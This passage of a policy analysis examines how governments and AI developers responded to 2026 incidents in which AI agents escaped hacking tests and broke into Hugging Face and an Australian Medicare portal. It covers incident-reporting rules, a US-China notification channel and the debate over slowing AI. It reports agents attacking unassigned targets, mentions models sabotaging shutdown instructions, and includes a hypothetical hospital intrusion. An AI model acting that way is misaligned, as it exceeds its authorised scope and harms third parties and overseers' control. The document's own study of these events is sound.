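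The government's response was strikingly large given that Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor. Part of it was already under way, since his government had promised national AI standards in July, but the emphasis on notification seems to come from this case. In a joint statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the ministers called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. When Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, the company had known about the breach for three weeks. After that, it would be odd for Australian officials to take OpenAI's assurances on trust, and their proposals for embedded experts and independent evaluation would make them less dependent on those assurances.

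Australia still wanted American developers to train models on its soil, because it expected this to give its authorities more access and influence. Marles argued that Australia had to engage with the companies to shape the technology. Australia is also an American ally, and OpenAI could send an executive to answer its legislators' questions. If the portal had belonged to China's health service, Chinese officials would have had to make sense of the same 12 weeks of silence, with much less reason to believe that the agent had only been looking up spending figures.

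OpenAI had treated the European Commission differently. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), Commission officials said on July 31 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their breaches before making them public. The EU had a reporting law and an office to receive reports. Australia had no federal oversight of AI models, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The comparison is imperfect, since the Hugging Face breach was already public when OpenAI traced it, but it suggests that companies notify governments sooner when the law specifies whom to tell.

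### Investigations and proposed laws

The European Commission investigated the companies even though they had given early notice. It sent each of them two requests for information and received their replies on November 24. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Fines can reach 3% of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg also expected the cases to add to tension with Washington, since President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Admissions by American companies could therefore cause a dispute between allies even before any rival state was involved.

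In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and planned to send demands to other organisations later. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The inquiry focused partly on whether the companies had taken reasonable precautions. A month earlier, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers whose hacking tests lead to real hacks should be liable for the harm.

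Congress reacted faster. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to disable their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down a model that had, for example, sabotaged a shutdown instruction or pursued a goal its developer did not intend. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports. The bill would also require companies to report incidents to the government, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026).

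The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited OpenAI's disclosure, but the bill might not cover the more capable of the two models involved. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill covers a system only if a company offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The more capable model, which helped break into Hugging Face, was an unreleased prototype with no customers.

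Anthropic also faced criticism from people who share its stated concerns. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic was racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and that in February it had dropped unilateral commitments to pause. It faced these charges despite having been relatively open about the summer's breaches.

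### Punished for the breach or for admitting it

Most of these consequences were formally about the breaches or about broader conduct. The FTC asked about precautions and the European Commission about risk assessment, and either could have asked the same questions after a leak. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also mentions a separate lawsuit in which eight state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection law. Australia, however, complained mainly about too little disclosure. OpenAI suffered more political damage from one late email about a minor intrusion than from any of the cases it chose to publish in September.

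The first FTC subpoenas and the European requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published the fullest accounts. Meta had confirmed its breach only after a leak. Google acknowledged on September 18 that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a safety test in May. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but Punto Informatico reports requests only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two may have had the most serious cases, but a lawyer advising another developer would still notice the pattern. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that disclosed voluntarily would attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

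A company deciding whether to disclose a breach also has to consider how likely outsiders are to discover it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach costs the company 10 once it is known, whoever reveals it, and that outsiders would discover a hidden breach with probability 0.2, adding a penalty C for concealment. Disclosure costs 10 and silence costs 0.2 × (10 + C) on average, so disclosure costs less only if C is above 40. If regulators halve the cost of the breach for companies that report promptly, that threshold falls to 15. If they leave the cost alone but better monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 0.5, the threshold falls to 10.

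Australia was unlikely to discover the Medicare breach on its own. Kwon agreed that it might never have done so without OpenAI's email. If the breach had stayed hidden, nobody would have demanded an apology or convened a hearing about it, but OpenAI sent the email anyway. The company may have expected the truth to come out, or its managers may have thought they owed Australia a warning. In either case, a competitor that watched the next two months would have seen that disclosing late can do a company more harm than disclosing promptly or staying silent.

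Searching is expensive too. By early October OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review some 50 petabytes of records. A developer that does not search saves that money and has nothing to report. Penalties for late notice therefore work properly only if the law also requires companies to monitor their models. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to do it badly or skip it.

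### Confidential reports or public pressure

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies, argues that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. It wants voluntary sharing kept separate from mandatory reporting, so that telling a competitor about a near miss does not create a legal duty to tell a regulator. Arnold and Llerena also favour confidentiality, but want much broader mandatory reporting than the Forum. They would let companies combine and anonymise some reports and, in an emergency, send a short notice first and the details later. Australia's review recommended exploring protections modelled on the country's "limited use" rules, which restrict how agencies can use what cyberattack victims tell them. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that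 companies can expect some protection from penalties if they report on time.

The opposing argument is that companies act when they are exposed. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said after the November announcement that AI companies are so rich that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. The review suggested exploring an offence of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing harm. The offence is only an option for now. Australian police had opened no investigation of OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

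The events of 2026 provide one important argument for public disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had belonged to a private sharing agreement for 16 months before the Hugging Face breach, yet Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's public post. That search exposed the fault behind Meta's breach. Despite their interest in confidentiality, Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts with much of the early analysis, which was possible only because the facts were public. OpenAI's promise to notify affected parties immediately also followed a public scandal.

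Publicity did not produce the earliest warnings, however. In May, OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but it did not tell the public until August. The company might have reported the sightings sooner through a protected channel, because they were embarrassing and had no known victim. Liability would have discouraged such a report, since it would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger before July.

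The two approaches conflict less if the law protects a company's report but not the conduct it describes. The law could bar a regulator from using a prompt notice as evidence, but still let it prove negligence by other means and penalise companies that fail to report. Publication could follow after a fixed period, once the victims had repaired their systems. This would have suited the Medicare case, where Services Australia needed a few days, not three months, to confirm and fix the flaw. Companies would still have an incentive not to look for incidents, and a company facing criminal charges might doubt that prosecutors would ignore what it had told them.

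Confidential reporting also makes cooperation between rivals harder, because the information stays with the government that receives it. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to share selected reports with close allies, and they note that the AI Act lets the EU exchange them with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. China is not a close American ally, and China and the EU would need considerable trust in each other before either relied on such an agreement. Anyone in China could read about the July breach in Hugging Face's post, but only OpenAI's post five days later revealed whose models were responsible. If OpenAI had instead sent a confidential report to the US or California government, Chinese officials might have had to wait for an American official to decide to tell them.

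## What governments agreed in 2026 and what they left open

By late September 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a line for their officials to tell each other about AI incidents. The agreement came two months after OpenAI's admission, but the talks had begun in the spring, after a different kind of announcement.

### From Mythos to Shenzhen

On April 7, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. It offered Mythos to selected organisations so they could strengthen their own systems. The group has since grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. It included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and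 Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, calls the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official AI talks between the United States and China. The two countries had held none since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

The Mythos announcement was news of an AI system's power, which in most of the formal models gives a rival more reason to hurry. It seems to have pushed governments toward both rivalry and cooperation. In June, Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with safeguards. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. The U.S. and Chinese governments also became more interested in talking. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think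 tank, write that Mythos appeared to change the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI and that it also worried Chinese specialists.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On May 19, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Bessent expected discussions on the protocol to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

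On September 20, Bessent met He Lifeng, China's senior economic official, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not say how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

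Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25 with an agreement on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the Chinese government's text, which are nearly identical. The two countries agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while Beijing wrote "artificial intelligence". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

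In a speech on November 10, Bessent raised expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen. He said the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The main AI result he announced after the leaders met on November 19 was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The Straits Times' report on his interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention the incident channel.

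The terms of the military pledge are unclear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the pledge appeared in no written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, without mentioning weapons. Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how the pledge would work as of November 28.

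*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Since then, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is running or that anyone has used it.

### What the July disclosures added

Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue two months before the July disclosures, so the disclosures cannot have caused it. They did not cause the September meeting either. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) appeared on July 21, the day of OpenAI's admission. According to Quartz (2026), five people knew of the plans by then and the United States had chosen Bessent to lead its delegation. But the agenda was still open, so the disclosures could have influenced what the two sides discussed.

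There are signs that the disclosed incidents influenced the talks. In May, Bessent said he worried that terrorists or criminals might get hold of powerful models. By late September he was also suggesting protocols for "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents", as Yeni Şafak paraphrased him in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The only new mechanism in the agreement was for incidents. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the two-year gap in official talks remarkable, citing the growing number of incidents at frontier developers. She wrote this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* on September 3, three weeks before the summit.

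But the idea of an incident channel was older than the breaches. Elmgren and Koh had proposed one before OpenAI's admission, and their list of suitable topics included malfunctions, loss of control and accidental effects across borders. They pointed out that Xi had singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, and that China's 2025 emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. On July 3, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva security institute GCSP, had already described national rules converging on prompt reports of serious incidents. A notification channel is also about the easiest thing for two suspicious governments to agree on, so it might well have been the first product of the talks even without the breaches.

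Trade may also explain the agreement. The September package included tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal and a two-month extension of the trade truce. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, where modest steps such as the AI channel and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications gave both leaders something to announce. Chinese commentators offered an explanation that does not depend on the breaches. According to Asia Times (2026), they said Washington wanted to talk because the Trump administration feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, especially after China signed partnerships with 28 countries in July.

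The disclosures probably did not make the matter more urgent, since the timetable did not shorten. The talks took place in September, as officials had planned in July, and the channel still had no public start date when the leaders met in Shenzhen. More likely, the disclosures gave officials who wanted an incident channel a real example to cite, Hugging Face, when before July they had to describe imaginary accidents. This probably made the proposal easier to explain and defend at home, but no negotiator on either side seems to have said so publicly.

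### What the channel lacked

Each government's September text had only one sentence about the channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement left out when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. Little had changed by the week of the Shenzhen summit, when Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, was still asking whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count, and who would be at each end of the channel.

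| What the channel needs | What the governments had made public by mid-November | What remained unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger | "Incidents" in September, "serious incidents" in November | Whether a harmless break-in, a theft or a near miss counts |
| Named officials | Nothing | Whether diplomats or engineers answer, and whether anyone answers at night |
| A deadline | Warnings should be "prompt" | Whether time runs from the breach, its discovery or the government's first knowledge of it |
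| A route from companies | Nothing | Which agency a developer must tell, and whether it must tell anyone |
| A next step | Nothing | What the receiving government should do, and what it may ask in return |

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Bessent saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. A government can do this only if it knows that one of its country's models is responsible, and in the Hugging Face case nobody knew this until a week after the attack had ended.

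The most serious gap is the lack of a route for information from companies, because they have the facts. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the channel with the centres that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987 to exchange notices about nuclear arms. Those notices concerned the governments' own weapons, so each government already had the information it needed to send. American AI models belong to private firms, and the federal government mostly relies on those firms to cooperate voluntarily. Trump's executive order of June 2026, for example, created a voluntary scheme under which developers give agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. A research prototype like the one that helped break into Hugging Face may never get close to release, so agencies might not see it under this scheme.

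State laws do not fill the gap, because a report to California's Office of Emergency Services goes to officials who have no role in talks with Beijing. China's four-hour reporting rule does not fill it either, because it applies to network operators, not developers.

### Competing designs

Elmgren and Koh's proposal is the closest to what the governments announced. It is for a voluntary channel that carries technical facts and creates no obligations, so neither side could demand a concession for joining. The channel would cover malfunctions, misuse by non-state actors, thefts by third parties and unintended effects across borders. It would not carry accusations or intelligence. Civilian agencies would run it, because military lines are the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. The US State Department could lead, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's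 main point of contact with frontier developers, could supply the expertise. China's foreign ministry and its Cyberspace Administration, the country's lead AI regulator, could fill the same roles for China. Staff would also exchange routine messages between emergencies to stay in practice.

The threshold for notifying the other side is the weak point of this design. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Probably none of the breaches that developers disclosed in 2026 would qualify. VOA reports that Triolo expects a much lower trigger, such as an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country. That trigger could have covered many of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI had contacted by October, if they had been in China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited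 by VOA, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A high threshold could leave the line unused for years, while a low one would require officials to sort through many minor notices, each of which reveals something about a company's models.

The proposal also assumes that officials can recognise an accident. Elmgren and Koh would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that have been attributed to a state. That leaves the unclear cases, which include almost every intrusion on its first day. The channel would be most useful if it accepted these, but each government would then have to tolerate questions that sound like accusations.

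A larger proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing body modelled on the two countries' regular talks about encounters at sea. It would develop shared definitions, exchange information routinely, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include company representatives, technical officials, and cybersecurity staff from both military and civilian bodies. The reviews would be valuable because comparing evidence after one incident may make each side's explanation of the next easier to believe. However, holding many meetings would also give either government more opportunities to cancel them in protest.

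A week before OpenAI's admission, MacCarthy and Schonander made a more limited proposal, that experts from the American and Chinese governments regularly compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find. Neither side would bargain or make its own precautions depend on the other's. The talks would exclude chip export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of releasing models for anyone to download. Their precedent is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each side already favoured that policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to say so.

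In the formal models, this approach works for precautions that benefit a state whatever its rival does, such as properly sealing a test environment. Chinese developers could have learned from the faulty test set-up through such an exchange. The exchange could not produce a slowdown, because each side's choice to slow down depends on the other's.

MacCarthy and Schonander also warn about who attends. In Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* traces the mismatch to different aims. Beijing saw the dialogue as a central part of the wider relationship, as climate talks had once been, while Washington saw it as a specialised forum for managing risk. Economic officials from both sides initially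 led the 2026 talks. Their ranks matched better, but AI safety became one item in a trade negotiation. The extended trade truce was due to expire around January 10, 2027, and the AI dialogue might not survive if the trade talks collapsed.

Triolo, Al-Sayed, and Elmgren and Koh disagree most about what should come first. Triolo puts domestic reporting duties first. Al-Sayed goes further and calls a nuclear-style channel pointless unless the companies are regulated. Elmgren and Koh accept that poor information at home could cause confusion, but they would start on a channel anyway because it takes time to build and waiting for mature reporting systems could take too long. The right order seems to depend on the kind of message. A government needs domestic reporting before it can warn others about its own country's models, as Triolo argues, but it needs only someone competent to answer the phone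 when another government calls with a question about an attack on a hospital.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that any design can achieve much more. VOA reports him as saying that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals cut corners under this condition. MacCarthy and Schonander nonetheless cite McGuire as favouring agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's own. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that a notification system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. The two views are compatible if Sun's applies to notices and McGuire's to limits.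 McGuire's assessment has held so far, because the only addition since September was an unwritten pledge.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose the channel exists in the form Elmgren and Koh propose. An American developer's agent gets out of a hacking test and enters the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. It damages the admissions system, and two hospitals turn patients away. This incident would meet even Chan's strict threshold.

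The hospital group has at most four hours to report the attack, so the Cyberspace Administration learns of it by Saturday evening. It knows only that someone used stolen passwords and servers rented in a third country. It asks CAISI whether any American test matches the attack. To get a useful answer, it must supply times and network addresses, which reveal something about what Chinese monitoring can detect.

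CAISI then asks the developers, who have no clear federal duty to reply. If the developer monitors its agents as closely as OpenAI did on September 20, when an alarm sounded within 15 minutes, the answer could reach Beijing the same night. With the monitoring OpenAI had in July, the developer would find nothing for a week. CAISI would then truthfully report that it knew of no such test, but a government behind an attack would say the same. Denying a test and then admitting to it days later might do more damage than silence. The protocol would therefore need separate replies for "we have checked and it is not ours" and "we do not know yet".

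Once the developer finds the run, it has to convince others that its account is true. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled that question by comparing evidence that each held separately, and the same method should work across a border. The developer could stop the agent and list the passwords it had taken and the files it had left behind. The hospital's engineers could check that list within hours. Chinese officials would probably also ask for the full record of the run, and American officials would probably refuse because it would show how the model works and which software flaws it can exploit. An extract covering only the hospital's systems might satisfy both. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such sensitive information.

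In Melanie Sisson's view, the technical staff might handle an AI agent's attack on a hospital themselves, but both leaders should be told quickly if the agent had reached a nuclear command system or something equally critical. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would currently convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

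The case is harder if the hospital notices nothing, as happened with the Australian Medicare portal. The developer would then have to start the exchange, and its government would have to decide whether to pass the news on. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the portal breach, which the company had taken about 54 days to discover. The GCSP article suggests a common deadline of 72 hours from discovery, which would have brought the notice forward to about day 57. That would have saved about 27 days, while better monitoring could have saved up to 54.

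If the roles were reversed, the Cyberspace Administration, which oversees security assessments of Chinese models before release, might get an answer from a Chinese developer faster than CAISI could from an American one. However, the US government might not believe that answer.

### Paris and the United Nations

Governments were also working on AI in larger groups before the July admissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that, within about six weeks, the G7 brought the heads of AI companies to meet its leaders in Évian, France, and the UN held a first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva for all 193 member states. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China was meanwhile promoting a world AI cooperation organisation, while G7 members discussed an American-led coalition to shape the rules. The rivalry that complicates bilateral talks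 between the US and China therefore also affects the choice of forum for wider cooperation.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the longest accounts of their own breaches, so promising to share alerts was a smaller step for them than it would have been for Google or Meta. The Call may reinforce disclosure among companies that already practice it, but it cannot connect the United States and China, since neither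 signed.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal was the most ambitious of the autumn but had the least backing.

| Step | Place on the scale | What holds it there |
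|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, agreed in May | Talking | Either side can stop at any time |
| US–China incident channel, September | Notifying, on paper | No trigger, staff or deadline made public |
| US–China exchange on testing, planned for November | Sharing safety methods, if it took place | No published result |
| US–China pledge on military AI, November | A common rule | Unwritten, with no way to check it |
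| Paris Call, November | Notifying, with some outside testing | Voluntary, and without the two leading AI powers |
| UN call, November | Talking, with common rules and oversight as the aim | No government is yet bound by anything |

The two powers also disagree about the UN proposal. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the UN should play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports. Guterres's framework could probably win Chinese support in principle by November 2027. But independent oversight would be much less effective without access to American companies, and that access would depend on the US government, which opposes such oversight.

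## How the disclosures entered the argument over the AI race

While officials prepared for the September talks, others cited the July breaches in an older argument over whether the United States should slow its AI development or press on to stay ahead of China. Both sides cited the same facts, and the Chinese government drew its own conclusions from them.

### The call to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders among the first signers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the full text. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's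 ability to understand or control the results. They said every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier, but they did not ask for a slowdown to begin.

The statement never mentions the break-ins. More than a thousand people at four competing companies had signed it by the day it appeared, so it was probably circulating before OpenAI's post of July 21. The admission may still have helped recruit signers. Anthropic's leaders probably also knew about their own company's breaches by then, since it had notified the victims the day before.

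On August 31, Anthropic wrote that the incidents had increased discussion of pacing, which it defined in two ways. Within one company, pacing means putting safety before speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means a coordinated mechanism that outsiders can verify, which Anthropic wanted "as soon as possible". In a September 4 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the models' behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the laboratories to coordinate. IFP, an American think tank, objected that "pacing" could cover many policies. It favoured some preparation but warned that slowing AI could delay economic growth and other benefits.

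In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 12, Amodei (2026) gave the Hugging Face breach as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He conceded that the breach had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried about the same behaviour in more capable agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He asked every frontier developer to act as if the breach had happened to it.

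The breach is good evidence for part of this argument. Agents attacked targets that nobody had given them, and the later cases at other companies make it hard to blame one developer's carelessness. The breach is much weaker evidence for the timeline of six to 12 months. The July agents broke into one company, which caught them, and extrapolating from that to the whole internet relies almost entirely on Amodei's first reason, the speed of progress.

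The breaches also may not have determined when he wrote. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

### A slowdown within the American lead

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

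1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because it raises legal difficulties.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

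According to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*, Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also allow embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

Amodei also wrote in the essay that American companies should slow down only as far as their lead over "authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party" allows, a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes critically in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If they slowed further, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead while running the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. If those projects escaped disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, he wanted Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and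 against remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

The two halves of the plan belong together because, if Chinese developers do not slow down, American developers can delay only by the length of their lead before they lose first place. With a six-month lead, they could take at most six extra months to reach any given level of ability. Amodei hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two". Without Chinese participation, that would require a lead of a year or two.

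The American lead may well be shorter. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) notes that some Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures. If American companies need more time than their lead provides, and China will not agree to slow down, they can gain that time only by holding China back. In this plan, chip controls are part of the safety policy, and much of the extra time comes from slowing Chinese developers.

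A theoretical argument supports this. In the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, a rival that knows it is too far behind to catch up takes fewer safety risks, so a longer American lead could make China more careful as well. But that result applies to a gap that already exists. A state that sees its competitor deliberately widening the gap has a reason to spend more on closing it, as the security dilemma would suggest.

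The limit also keeps the slowdown from being a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because even a state that intended to win the race could agree to slow down if it could stop before it lost its lead.

Amodei would reply that a larger gesture is too dangerous without verification. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 观察者网, summarises his argument that China would gain the advantage if the United States restrained itself on trust and China did not. In an interview with CBS on September 13, he said he did not know whether a joint speed limit was possible but that everyone should try for one. In the middle column of the worked example, a state that holds back alone does worst, which supports his caution.

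### What Beijing rejected

China's state-backed newspaper Global Times replied within a day, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" on September 13. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, Global Times' editorial accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI with technological barriers and to exclude China from global governance. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

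China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the American executives' plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," its editorial added, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The comparison fits Amodei's second step, which is for democracies only, but is less fair to the third, which includes China, though only after others have had the chance to settle the standards.

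None of these replies denied that AI was dangerous. On September 14, the day of Guo's remarks, a Chinese standards body published an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, the first of Amodei's two reasons, and called for vigilance over whether AI's speed and direction might exceed human control. Some of the open disbelief appeared on an American technology forum. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) found the word "marketing" 81 times in one discussion of OpenAI's admission there, and rebuked readers who dismissed the breach as a stunt.

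Chinese officials were not all worried about the same danger, however. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes a September 13 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, that listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Citing the abilities of American companies' models, Chen warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks, with serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. He was concerned about what the United States could do with such models, whereas an American reader of the Hugging Face accounts might see models that their owner could not control. The standards body's fear of losing control gives Beijing a reason to cooperate with Washington, but Chen's fear gives it a reason to prepare against an attack.

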